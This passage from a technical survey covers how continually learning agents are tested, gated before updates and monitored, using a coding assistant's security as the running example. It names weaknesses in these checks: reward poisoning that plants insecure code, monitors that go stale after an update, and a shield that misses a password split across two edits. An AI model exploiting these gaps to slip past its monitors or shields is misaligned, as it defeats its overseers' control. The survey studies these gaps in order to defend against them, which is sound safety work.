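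Reward is a poor test oracle for security because an agent can get more of it by breaking a rule, as Shen's did. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it gets less reward than it should. The paper's method, STARLA, searches only for functional faults.

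### STARLA, step by step

When failures are rare, random testing mostly runs episodes in which nothing goes wrong. STARLA instead uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates, in this case whole episodes.

1. The tester runs the agent from random starting situations and stores the episodes.
2. STARLA groups states that look alike to the agent. Two states belong together if, for every action, the agent's value estimates round up to the same multiple of a chosen width. With a width of 1, a state with estimates of 4.2 and 7.9 for its two actions belongs with a state at 4.7 and 7.3, because both round up to 5 and 8.
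3. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to predict from the groups an episode passes through whether the agent will reach an unsafe state.
4. STARLA scores each episode on its total reward, its predicted chance of a fault, and the average gap in probability between the agent's chosen action and the runner-up. It favours low rewards, high predicted chances and small gaps, since a slight change of situation may tip a close decision.
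5. It creates new episodes by joining parts of two episodes that pass through the same group of states, or by altering one step at random.
6. It saves every episode that passes the threshold on at least one score, keeps the best candidates for the next round, and stops when it has satisfied all three thresholds or run out of rounds.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tried STARLA on agents trained for Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, in which it drives a car out of a valley. STARLA found significantly more functional faults than random testing did with the same number of generated episodes.

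Both tasks are tiny compared with writing code. STARLA also assumes a short list of possible actions and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, whereas a language model usually picks each token partly at random. And it assumes that nobody has tampered with the reward, which matters for security because an attacker who raises the reward for an insecure edit also makes the search less likely to flag episodes with that edit.

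An update can make STARLA's saved episodes obsolete. An episode is valid evidence against a policy only if the policy, started in the same state, would choose every recorded action. Schaul and colleagues measured policy churn in DoubleDQN and found that each update changed the chosen action in about 9% of states. At that rate, if the changes were independent, a 20-step episode would still be valid after one update with probability 0.91²⁰, or about 15%. The new policy may well still have the fault in a slightly different form, so an operator should save the episode's starting state and let the new checkpoint act from there instead of replaying the old actions.

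The classifier also becomes outdated, because its groups of states come from the old policy's value estimates. Zolfagharian and colleagues face a mild form of this problem because some of their classifier's data comes from the agent's training, and early episodes may not match the finished policy. They therefore sample later episodes more often. A continual learner has no finished policy, so the operator would have to keep updating the classifier.

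### Fuzzing, paired tests and altered observations

Fuzzing tests a program with large numbers of altered inputs to find ones that break it. MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang published in 2022, applies this to policies. According to Betten and colleagues, it keeps a pool of starting situations and alters them at random. It gives priority to situations in which a small alteration changed the total reward a lot, and to those that led to episodes unlike any seen before. It measures how unusual an episode is by fitting a probability model to the episodes so far.

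After an update, MDPFuzz can still use its pool of situations, but the stored measurements describe the old policy. If the new policy is most fragile in different situations, the old measurements will misdirect the search until MDPFuzz collects new ones.

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody can write a reliable oracle. The tester runs the policy on two related cases and checks whether the results are related as they should be. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give a Cart-Pole example based on a method by Eniser and others. A policy that can balance the pole from one starting angle should also balance it from a smaller, easier angle. Gross and colleagues found more than 100 cases in which a trained policy passed the harder test and failed the easier one.

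A similar rule for the coding assistant might be that if it keeps passwords out of the log files in a large project, it should also do so after someone deletes unrelated files. This rule doesn't refer to any particular policy, so it stays valid after an update, although the operator has to run both cases again. However, it can miss a complete regression, because an assistant that now writes passwords to the log files in both cases still satisfies the rule.

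Differential testing compares several networks on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of an error. The operator of a continual learner can compare its old and new checkpoints this way, but someone still has to decide which version was right.

Adversarial testing alters what the agent observes. One common technique, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how each number in the observation affects the probability of the agent's preferred action, then shifts every number by a small fixed amount to make that action less likely. Gross and colleagues used this method against a Mountain Car policy and found most of the vulnerable states at the start of the episode and where the car builds up speed to leave the valley.

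The calculation depends on the weights, so the tester should repeat it after every update. Old perturbations may still work on the new policy, but they no longer show how well the best available attack would do. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that such attacks produce unrealistic states. This objection is weaker when an attacker controls the input, as with a file that the assistant reads. But words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attacks on text need a different kind of search.

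### What a current tool covers

Gimitest is an open-source tool that can run all these kinds of test. Most simulators have a reset function, which starts an episode, and a step function, which carries out an action. Gimitest inserts the tester's code before and after each call to these functions. That code can set up the starting situation, alter an observation, check for failure or record what happened.

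Gross and colleagues used it to test a publicly available policy for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They varied only the initial force on the craft, from −1000 to 1000 in each of two directions. They searched for crashes with random testing, an evolutionary search and a version of MDPFuzz without its model of past episodes. The evolutionary search and the fuzzer found separate clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the initial force pushed the craft down and to the right. Even with only two numbers to vary, the search method affected which weaknesses the tester saw.

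The tool can also show how uneven a policy's skill is. In Connect Four, Gross and colleagues fixed the first player's opening move and let the trained policies play on. The second player won every game after four of the seven openings and lost every game after the other three. An average win rate would not show this pattern, which an opponent could exploit by choosing the opening.

Gross and colleagues' workflow goes from training to testing to deployment, and returns to training if the tests find faults. It has no step for a policy that changes after deployment. An operator could run Gimitest on every new checkpoint, but the tool doesn't yet run tests in parallel, which would limit how much the operator could test between frequent updates.

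### Tests that work on more than one policy

A test that one policy fails may be easy for another. Betten and colleagues measured this on simplified versions of four Atari games. For each game, they trained more than 100 policies with PPO and picked two groups of similar strength, one for selecting tests and one for evaluating them. They ran MDPFuzz against the best-performing policy until the tool had found at least 20,000 failures. They then ran tests from this pool on 20 policies that had not been used in the selection. A policy failed a test if it lost the game within ten steps.

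| Game | Unseen policies' failure rate on tests chosen with one policy | Increase when 15 policies chose the tests | Tests chosen with one policy that were confirmed solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | about 5 points | 74.3% |
| Breakout | 23.5% | about 17 points | 62.6% |
| Seaquest | 49.8% | about 11 points | 89.0% |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | about 6 points | 38.3% |

In Breakout, when one strong policy had failed a test, other strong policies failed it less than a quarter of the time. The rate was high in Space Invaders, but for most of those tests Betten and colleagues found no policy that could pass. They suspect that many of the tests were impossible, and failing an impossible test is not evidence of a flaw in the policy.

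Multi-Policy Test Case Selection chooses tests by running each candidate with a set of policies. A candidate's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if none pass. With 15 policies, the hardest test that can qualify is one that only one policy passes.

To keep the tests varied, the method places each candidate on a grid and keeps only the most difficult test in each cell. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ during the test, and the other measures how confident the policies are about what to do. Betten and colleagues compared this with taking the 2,500 most difficult candidates. In Space Invaders, the grid raised the number of different observations per test from 2.3 to about 31, but in Breakout it lowered the number slightly, from 14.4 to 12.2. In Asterix, selecting by difficulty alone produced a suite that nearly every policy failed. One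 policy accounted for 91% of all the passes, so the suite mostly separated that policy from the rest.

The method worked better when it also guided the search for candidates. When a genetic algorithm used the difficulty score from the start, unseen policies failed the resulting suites more often than suites chosen with one policy. The difference was about 23 points in Asterix, 15 in Breakout, 14 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders.

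These results apply only partly to a continual learner. The 20 unseen policies were trained separately, whereas a new checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it. Old tests might therefore transfer better between neighbouring checkpoints than tests did in Breakout, then become less useful as the policy continues to change.

The method's main weakness for security is that it discards every test that all the policies fail. If every version of the assistant proposes the same insecure edit, the method gives a score of zero to the test that reveals the problem. Such shared failures are likely if the operator selects tests using saved checkpoints of one agent, because the checkpoints share most of their history. The operator would need another way to confirm that a test is solvable, such as a secure edit written by a programmer.

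The method also requires a lot of computation. The genetic search produced 200 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds and ran each candidate with 15 policies, for a total of three million test runs per game, not counting the computation needed to train the policies. The computation grows in proportion to the number of policies, but each additional policy helps less. The highest possible difficulty score is 0.80 with five policies, 0.93 with 15 and 0.95 with 20.

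*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* derives tests from the task instead of from other policies. A search algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task. The states where the search has to backtrack indicate danger, and the tests place the agent near these states to check whether it escapes the danger. The tests remain valid when the policy is updated, but might not if the environment changes.

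An operator with a reusable test suite still needs to check whether it detects real mistakes. One way is mutation testing, in which the tester introduces faults and counts how many the suite detects. *µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) presents a mutation testing tool for deep reinforcement learning. A summary from their lab, *Would your tests catch a real bug in a reinforcement-learning agent?* (2025), explains that they first collected and classified real faults in reinforcement learning code, then designed artificial ones to match. For a continual learner, the operator could introduce such a fault into a copy of the learning rule, run the copy through several updates, and check whether the suite detects the damage.

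### Old attacks and new ones

A test suite built from past attacks can make an agent look more secure than it is, even if the operator runs it on every checkpoint. The clearest evidence comes from Go. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human player, but they have a known weakness: an opponent can lead the program to form a ring of connected stones, which it wrongly treats as safe, and then capture the whole ring.

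In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first trained the program on positions from this kind of attack. The second alternated between training a new attacker and training the program against it. The third replaced the program's network with one of a different design. Some of the defended programs resisted the attacks that researchers had already found, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably used variations of the same ring.

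An operator who tested only with recorded attacks would have wrongly concluded that some of these defences worked. A better measure is how much effort a new attacker needs to beat the current checkpoint. Measuring this takes far more work than rerunning a suite of recorded attacks, so an operator who updates every two hours could probably do it only for occasional checkpoints.

The attackers in these experiments trained against a fixed program. A continual learner keeps changing, which might make a new attack harder to find or cause it to stop working sooner. But the repeated rounds of defence in Go also changed the program many times without removing the weakness.

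### Testing how an agent goes on learning

All the tests above examine a fixed policy. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, test what the agent becomes after further learning. They note that earlier researchers had put trained agents into changed environments but not let them learn there. Their tool, AlphaTest, changes the environment, continues the agent's training, and checks whether the agent adapts and whether it can still do its original task.

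In their version of Cart-Pole, the agent earns one point for every step that the pole stays up, with a maximum of 500. Cart-Pole counts as solved if the agent averages at least 475 over 100 episodes. AlphaTest can make the task harder by changing properties such as the mass of the cart or the length of the pole. For each changed environment it proceeds as follows:

1. It trains several copies of the agent in the changed environment for a fixed period, each with different random numbers.
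2. A copy has adapted if it averages at least 380, which is 20% below the usual standard. If more than half of the copies adapt, AlphaTest counts the agent as able to handle that environment.
3. It then tests the adapted copies in the original environment. A copy that averages less than 450, about 5% below the usual standard, has regressed.

Each environment requires several full training runs, so AlphaTest can't try every combination of properties. It searches for the frontier between environments the agent can adapt to and those it can't. It first makes the environment harder in growing steps until adaptation fails, then repeatedly halves the distance between an environment where the agent adapted and one where it failed. It stops when the two differ by no more than a chosen amount, for example 5%.

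Suppose only the cart's mass changes, and the agent adapts to a mass of 4 but not 8. AlphaTest might then test masses of 6 (success), 7 (failure), 6.5 (success) and 6.75 (failure). The last success and failure differ by less than 4%, so the search ends after four environments. With five copies of the agent trained in each, locating this one point on the frontier takes 20 training runs, plus those that found the initial success at 4 and failure at 8.

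AlphaTest estimates the results for untested environments from their nearest tested neighbours. It then draws two maps, one of the environments where the agent adapts and one of those where it adapts without losing its original skill. Biagiola and Tonella evaluated the tool with three learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) in four control environments. They intend the maps to help developers decide whether it is safe to turn on learning after release.

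The map of lost skills is the more useful one for security, but also the less dependable. Biagiola and Tonella observe that its boundary is often broken up, so results from one environment may not predict what happens in a neighbouring one. The summary score also counts an environment as free of regression when up to half of the adapted copies regress, so two copies in five could forget a security fix without affecting the score. To show by the 3/n rule that the chance of regression is below 10%, an operator would need 30 copies without a single failure in each environment. For the four environments in the example, that means 120 training runs instead of 20.

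AlphaTest users can replace the reward thresholds with their own conditions, including safety conditions. For the coding assistant, the changed environment could be a new version of a popular library. The assistant would have adapted if it wrote working code for the new version, and regressed if it failed any test in the old security suite.

Biagiola and Tonella change only the environment and leave the task the same, so their experiments don't cover an attacker who corrupts the reward. Their search could be extended to that case. The tester would vary the number of false ratings instead of the cart's mass, and look for the number at which half of the copies adopt the attacker's behaviour. Hillel and colleagues planted insecure code with 200 poisoned examples, so the tester could start with a range of 0 to 200 and halve it five times to find the critical number to within ten. The result would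 hold only for that way of writing the ratings, however, and the Go results suggest that an attacker who runs a new search may need fewer.

Later work has taken up only parts of this approach. Biagiola and Tonella themselves published a method in 2024 that, as Gross and colleagues describe it, searches for starting situations in which a trained policy fails. Plasticine, Yuan and colleagues' collection of remedies for loss of plasticity, also includes a series of test environments ordered by how much they change. The series begins with ordinary Atari games, where the data shifts only because the agent is learning. These environments measure how well agents keep learning, which corresponds to AlphaTest's first map, and were not designed to show whether agents keep a particular security behaviour.

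### How often security researchers test for change

*SoK*, the review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, covers 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 on tasks such as defending networks and finding software flaws. Two reviewers assessed each paper and judged that 34.9% did not address the non-stationarity of their task and 19.7% addressed only some of it. In the remaining 45.5%, the task was stationary or the researchers handled the changes adequately. The most common mistake was assuming that other parties, such as an attacker, never change their behaviour.

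The papers also gave no indication of training the agent more than once in 57.6% of cases. This is a serious gap in research on learners, because the same learning rule can produce different policies from the same starting point.

One of the review's recommendations is that researchers show a policy has settled before they stop training. This suits continual learners poorly because their policies never settle. An operator would instead have to show that the learner's security behaviour stays within limits while the rest of its policy changes.

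The review includes an experiment on a simulated network of 13 computers, where a defending agent tries to keep an attacker away from a critical server. The B-line attacker heads straight for the server, while the Meander attacker tries to take over the whole network on the way. The researchers trained defenders against one attacker or a mixture of both, then tested them against each attacker. The table gives average scores, where zero is the best possible.

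| Defender trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A developer who trained and tested a defender only against B-line would have seen a good score and not known that the defender did much worse against Meander. Training against a mixture of attackers reduced the damage from an unfamiliar one, but each specialist still did better against its own opponent. *SoK* reports that the mixed defender also did best against the mixture, but its lead over the B-line specialist is only 1.2 points, well within the uncertainty of both averages.

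Even the order of moves affected the scores. Defenders that had always moved before the attacker in training scored −17.2 when tested under the same conditions and −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

The defenders did not learn during these tests, so the scores measure how well a frozen policy performs against a new opponent. A defender that kept learning might recover against Meander, but it might also forget how to stop B-line. Researchers could measure both effects with AlphaTest's procedure by continuing to train the B-line specialist against Meander and then testing it against B-line again.

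## Experiments: checking each update and monitoring the running agent

An operator who updates an agent every two hours must decide twelve times a day whether to replace the checkpoint in use with a new one. An update gate makes this decision before release, and a monitor checks for failures afterwards. Researchers have built gates that rarely accept a worse policy, but these gates need many test episodes and can also block most of the useful updates. Monitors need fewer resources to run, but some work only with the policy they were built for.

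### Judging a new policy from the old one's records

The cheapest evidence about a new checkpoint is the record of what its predecessor did. Importance sampling reuses that record by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. If the old assistant chose an edit with probability 0.2 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.3, the episode counts 1.5 times. When an episode has several actions, the weights multiply:

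estimate = R × product over all steps of [π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)],

where R is the episode's return, meaning its total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over enough episodes, these estimates approach the new policy's true return, although nobody has run it.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh build an update gate on such estimates. They use a fifth of the recorded episodes to search for a promising policy and the rest to test it. The test computes a lower confidence limit on the new policy's average return, using a method from their paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). If the limit reaches the operator's minimum, the gate adopts the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use.

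The most cautious version of the test, which makes no assumption about how the estimates are distributed, approved an improvement on Mountain Car after 900 episodes. A version that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data could approve improvements after as few as 50. Thomas and colleagues allowed an error rate of 5%, but the test wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in their other two tasks.

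The 5% error rate applies to each update separately. The original paper put the chance of at least one wrong approval over k updates at no more than 2δ, where δ is the error rate for one update. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this upper bound to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, or 40 hours at one update every two hours.

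Importance sampling works poorly for long episodes because an episode's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.2, the upper end of PPO's usual clipping range, the episode's weight is about 7 × 10¹⁵. If each ratio is 0.8, the weight is practically zero. A few episodes then determine the whole estimate, and the confidence limit becomes too loose to justify approving any update.

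The old policy's records also contain no examples of mistakes it never made. Suppose the old assistant never proposed an edit that exposes a password, and the new one would do so 5% of the time. Estimating the new assistant's failure rate from the records gives zero, because there is no recorded failure to reweight. Estimating its rate of secure edits instead gives about 95%, because the weights of the recorded edits average 0.95. Thomas and colleagues' gate errs in the safe direction because it sets a lower limit on a return that can't be negative. Operators who use it for security should therefore score secure results instead of counting failures.

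### Allowing for a changing world

Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, and they warn that their guarantee is only approximate otherwise. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replace this with a weaker assumption, that each policy's performance changes smoothly over time. Their gate, SPIN, compares forecasts:

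1. For every past episode, it uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate policy would have scored.
2. It fits a curve to these scores and extends the curve to a future episode.
3. It makes many artificial histories by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations from the curve. Refitting the curve to each history shows how uncertain the forecast is.
4. It does the same for the current policy, and adopts the candidate only if the low end of its forecast lies above the high end of the current policy's.

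Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests vary with the seasons. They compared it with a gate that assumes no change and with a version of SPIN without the safety test. The table shows how often each method deployed a policy worse than the trusted one it started with. The target was at most 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Gate that assumes no change | No safety test |
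|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The gate that assumes no change did worst when the environment changed slowly. When change is fast, the recorded scores vary too much to give the confidence required to adopt a new policy, so the gate keeps the trusted one. When change is slow, the scores vary less, and the gate adopts new policies based on outdated scores. An operator therefore can't justify ignoring change just because it is gradual.

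SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the two higher speeds. Its confidence intervals are exact only as the number of episodes approaches infinity. It reuses old test data so that it can run fewer new episodes. It needs the old policy's action probabilities, so an operator has to record them when the agent acts.

SPIN's main assumptions exclude much of what matters for security. Performance must not jump, but a coding assistant's performance may jump when a new library version comes out or an attacker starts a campaign. The agent must also not cause the changes itself, but an assistant's edits alter the projects it later works on. Programmers' slowly shifting preferences fit the assumptions better.

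### Accept, reject or defer

Running the new checkpoint avoids the problems with old records but requires test episodes. Ma and Wu draw fresh episodes for every decision and measure how many bad updates a gate stops and how much useful learning it prevents.

Before each check, their gate locks in the candidate policy, the tasks to protect and the number of episodes. It then pairs each candidate episode with a comparison policy's episode that starts from the same situation. A pair scores 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the comparison policy succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. On the new task, the candidate's success rate must be at least 5 percentage points higher than the current policy's. On each old task, it may be at most 5 points lower than a stored reference policy's.

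The gate computes a confidence interval for each of these differences. It accepts the candidate if the lower end of every interval meets the requirement, and rejects it if the upper end of any interval falls short. Otherwise it defers the decision, and the current policy stays in use. An operator can retest a deferred candidate, but only with new episodes and a new share of the error budget.

The error budget limits the chance that the gate ever accepts an update that breaks a requirement. The attempt numbered t receives the share

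α_t = 6δ / (π²t²),

where π is here the number 3.14. The shares add up to δ however many attempts follow. With δ = 5%, the first attempt may use 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the hundredth 0.0003%. This removes the growth in Thomas and colleagues' limit of kδ, but later updates need stronger evidence.

The amount of evidence depends greatly on the type of interval. A Hoeffding interval uses only the fact that each score lies between −1 and 1. If an update must pass m comparisons with a tolerance of ε, this interval can confirm an unchanged skill only with

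n ≥ 2 ln(2m/α_t) / ε²

pairs per comparison. With three comparisons and a tolerance of 5 points, the first update needs 4,229 pairs for each. That makes 25,374 episodes in total, even if the two policies get the same result in every pair.

Ma and Wu's alternative counts wins and losses separately and computes an exact binomial interval for each. If the two policies never disagree, the number of pairs needed falls to

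n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε), with β = α_t / (4m),

which is 117 for the first update. The table applies both formulas to later updates, again with three comparisons and no disagreements.

| Update | Pairs per comparison, Hoeffding | Pairs per comparison, paired binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,229 | 117 |
| 10 | 7,913 | 207 |
| 100 | 11,597 | 297 |
| 1,000 | 15,281 | 386 |

The number of pairs needed grows slowly. At one update every two hours, an operator would reach the thousandth update after 83 days and would then need a little over three times as many pairs as at the start.

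These are best cases. With 117 pairs, one loss prevents acceptance even if all the other pairs agree. Ma and Wu expect that policies that share all their weights across tasks, as large neural networks do, may disagree much more often. A tolerance of 5 points is also too wide for most security requirements. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the first update needs about 6,000 pairs per comparison, or 12,000 episodes, which is four times the number that the 3/n rule requires for a single clean test. The hundredth update needs about 15,200 pairs per comparison, or 91,000 episodes across all three comparisons.

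### How much learning the gate prevents

Ma and Wu tested the gates in a simulation where an agent pushes an object towards a target with one action. The agent starts with two tasks and receives eight more, one at a time. Each new task comes with four candidate updates, one of which leaves the old tasks untouched. With 32 repetitions, this gives 256 opportunities to update.

Every gate first received the same stream of candidate updates, regardless of which ones it accepted. The paired gate accepted 31.6% of them with 2,000 test episodes per update and 89.5% with 20,000. The Hoeffding gate accepted none in either case. No accepted update broke a requirement.

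In a second set of runs, the gate's decisions determined which policy the agent continued to learn from. The table gives the results with 2,000 episodes per update. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate met every requirement but the agent did not adopt any candidate that did. Replay means training on a mixture of new and old examples.

| Method | Updates adopted | Adopted updates that broke a requirement | Opportunities missed | Final success over all ten tasks |
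|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0% | none adopted | 100% | 31.4% |
| Training on the new task, no gate | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 5.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | none adopted | 100% | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 0% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

The paired gate's formula explains why it adopted so few updates. The gate divides its 2,000 episodes equally among the new task and every old task it protects. If it accepts the first three updates, the fourth requires six comparisons, which leaves 166 pairs of episodes for each. By then the gate needs 185 pairs to pass even an unchanged skill. It can't accept the fourth update or any later one, because the required number keeps rising while the budget stays the same. Three updates out of eight is 37.5%, almost exactly the rate that Ma and Wu measured.

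A gate can therefore stop a continual learner from updating without anyone intending it. The operator would see that no harmful updates had been adopted, while the agent became unable to accept even a security fix. To avoid this, the operator has to raise the test budget as the list of protected tasks grows, or stop protecting some of them.

Replay did better without any gate. The 5.9% of its updates that broke a requirement did so by improving too little on the new task, and none of them damaged an old skill. But the simulation was very simple and had no attacker. Replay can't be expected to remove false feedback, since it would store the false examples and train on them again. A gate might catch the resulting bad update if one of its tasks tests the behaviour the attacker chose.

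Stopping early could save episodes when the answer is clear, but Ma and Wu's intervals are valid only for a number of pairs fixed in advance. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses tests that stay valid however often the operator looks at the results. The design builds on *SGM* (2025), which lets an agent modify itself only with statistical evidence of improvement and limits the chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help. Sengupta reports that two strong models solved four and five more tasks out of 52 in live programming experiments, but those experiments left out this statistical gate because it took too long to run, so the gains don't show whether it works.

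Simulated test episodes are easier to collect, but an update check that relies on them inherits the simulator's errors. Ma and Wu fitted a simple model to an environment it couldn't represent accurately, then searched for the action that scored best in the model. After 256 adaptive queries, the chosen action succeeded 40.8 percentage points more often in the model than in the true environment. When they drew fresh episodes from the model for every query, the gap was still 41.9 points. New simulated users would likewise do little to improve a coding assistant's test if the simulation misrepresents how programmers react.

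### Protecting what the agent learned after release

The comparison policy determines which losses a gate can detect. If the gate compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, an agent that loses 4 percentage points at each update could pass every check while falling from 90% to 50% in ten updates.

Comparing every checkpoint with the original policy prevents this but doesn't protect skills the agent learns later. Ma and Wu give a constructed example in which an agent's success on a task rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. The last value is within 0.05 of the first, so the gate accepts the update that caused the drop. Similarly, if the coding assistant learned to keep passwords out of log files only after release, a comparison with the released version wouldn't protect that skill.

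They fix this by replacing the reference policy as the agent improves. After accepting an update, the gate makes the new policy the reference for an old task if the lower end of the new policy's interval for that task is at least zero, which means it is very probably no worse than the current reference. In the example, the policy with 0.90 would become the reference, and a later policy with 0.26 would fail. The reference can't get worse unless an interval was wrong, and the error budget covers that possibility.

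This remedy protects only improvements that the gate can confirm. A real gain of 2 points may be too small to detect with the available episodes, and the agent can then lose it. The remedy also assumes that each task's mix of situations stays the same. Ma and Wu limit the number of references, and a task loses its protection when its reference is removed.

### Gates for agents that revise written instructions

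An agent whose model weights are frozen can keep learning by revising the instructions it works from. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for such an agent at the bank BMO Financial Group. The agent audits documents submitted with mortgage applications. It follows more than 100 written procedures, called skills, such as one for checking a payslip.

A language model studies recent errors and proposes changes to the skills. ESCROW then tests the revised agent on current cases and on a sample of older ones that earlier versions solved. The gate requires

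pass rate in category c ≥ (1 − ε) × starting pass rate in category c

for every category, with ε set to 5%. The categories are routine cases, cases where the agent tends to invent information, and special cases that the bank's policies don't explicitly cover. Revisions that pass must also compete on accuracy and cost before the bank adopts one.

In one run, the gate rejected four of nine candidates. Each of the four beat an existing version on overall accuracy and cost, but did worse in one category than the rule allowed. A gate that checked only the overall score would have let them compete. Checking each category is useful for security because a serious failure may affect only a small category of requests.

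Some of those rejections may have been due to chance. The run used only 40 current cases, or about 13 per category, so one more failure could lower a category's pass rate by more than 5%. ESCROW compares measured rates directly, without the confidence intervals that Ma and Wu use. Removing the rule also made little difference to the final pass rate on unseen cases, which was 74.3% without it and 76.2% with it, each give or take about six points.

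The evidence for keeping old cases is stronger. Shu and colleagues replayed four successive 15-day periods of production feedback, with 210 cases in each. When ESCROW discarded the cases it had solved in earlier rounds, the pass rate on past cases fell from 85.7% to 70% over the four rounds. The rate stayed near 84% when ESCROW kept those cases, both as test cases and as examples for the model that rewrites the skills. The agent learned new cases about equally well either way.

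The pass rate would be a poor measure of security because it counts a case as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. An assistant that exposes a password in half of its attempts would still pass 87.5% of the time. A security gate should count a case as passed only if all three attempts are secure, which would lower this assistant's pass rate to 12.5%.

Written skills have a clear advantage over weights because each revision produces a list of changed sentences that a compliance officer can read and approve, while no one can review an update to billions of weights this way. The bank can also undo a single change to the written skills.

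### Predicting violations from the agent's own estimates

A gate can't test every situation, so some failures will appear only in use. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that tries to predict these failures. It uses the agent's Q-values, the agent's estimates of the reward each action will bring.

SMARLA groups states with similar Q-values, as STARLA does, and keeps a list of the groups the current episode has passed through. At every step, a random forest uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation. The variation among the decision trees' estimates gives a confidence interval around the forest's estimate. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. This gives earlier warnings than waiting for the estimate itself to reach 50%, but more false alarms.

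Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a monitor for each of three agents and tested it on 1,000 new episodes. In Cart-Pole, a violation occurred when the cart left its permitted range, and in Mountain Car, it occurred when the car crossed the left border. The third agent drove on a simulated three-lane motorway, where a violation was a collision.

| Task | Violations predicted | Episodes with a false alarm | Average warning before a violation |
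|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The results for the two small tasks are excellent. On the motorway, the monitor missed a third of the collisions, gave false alarms in about as many episodes as it correctly predicted collisions, and left little time to react.

False alarms would be a bigger problem where failures are rarer than in these tests, in which 6% to 13% of episodes ended in a violation. For example, a coding assistant that handles a million requests and fails on 0.1% of them would fail 1,000 times. A monitor that caught every failure but gave a false alarm on 1% of the other requests would produce 1,000 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

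SMARLA's dependence on Q-values also makes it vulnerable to updates. In Cart-Pole, SMARLA puts two states in the same group if their Q-values round up to the same multiples of 0.11. If an update raised every Q-value by 0.11, the agent would still choose the same actions, but every state would move to a different group. Some states would move to groups that were new to the monitor, and others to groups that used to represent different situations, so the monitor would evaluate them using what it had learned from those situations.

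Zolfagharian and colleagues describe two ways to handle an unfamiliar group: stopping the agent or ignoring the group. They chose to ignore such groups because few appeared in their tests. After an update there could be many, and a monitor that ignored them all would have little information left to use. An operator could instead treat a rise in unfamiliar groups as a sign that the monitor is out of date, but this would not reveal states that had moved into the wrong familiar group.

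The SMARLA paper states that the method doesn't depend on how far the agent's training has progressed. This may hold if the operator builds a new monitor for each agent, but the experiments don't test one monitor on successive checkpoints. Retraining the monitor after every update would require many labelled failures. The training data for Cart-Pole included 215 unsafe episodes out of 2,200, and a coding assistant that fails once in 1,000 episodes would have to run about 215,000 to produce as many. SMARLA also relies on Q-values, which a policy gradient learner may not compute.

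### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield checks each action and blocks any that breaks a rule, so the agent has to do something else. For the coding assistant, a shield could compare every proposed edit with the project's stored passwords and reject any edit that contains one.

Unlike SMARLA, such a rule doesn't depend on the policy's internal values, so updating the policy can't make it outdated. It can still become outdated when the environment changes, for example if the project starts storing its passwords somewhere else. The shield also blocks only what the rule describes. If the assistant writes half of a password in one edit and half in another, a shield that checks single edits for complete passwords will let both through.

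Continued learning can weaken a shield in another way. Suppose the assistant proposes an insecure edit, the shield replaces it with a secure one, and the user accepts the replacement. If the operator's software credits the reward to the original proposal, the learning rule makes the insecure edit more likely. The policy then becomes steadily less secure, but users don't notice as long as the shield works.

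The operator can prevent this by giving blocked proposals a penalty instead of the user's reward. However, an insecure edit that the shield fails to recognise brings no penalty, so the agent may learn to make such edits more often if users like them. The operator should therefore track how often the shield blocks proposals, but a falling rate could mean either that the policy has improved or that it has shifted to insecure edits that the shield's rule doesn't cover.

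### Detecting change and starting to adapt

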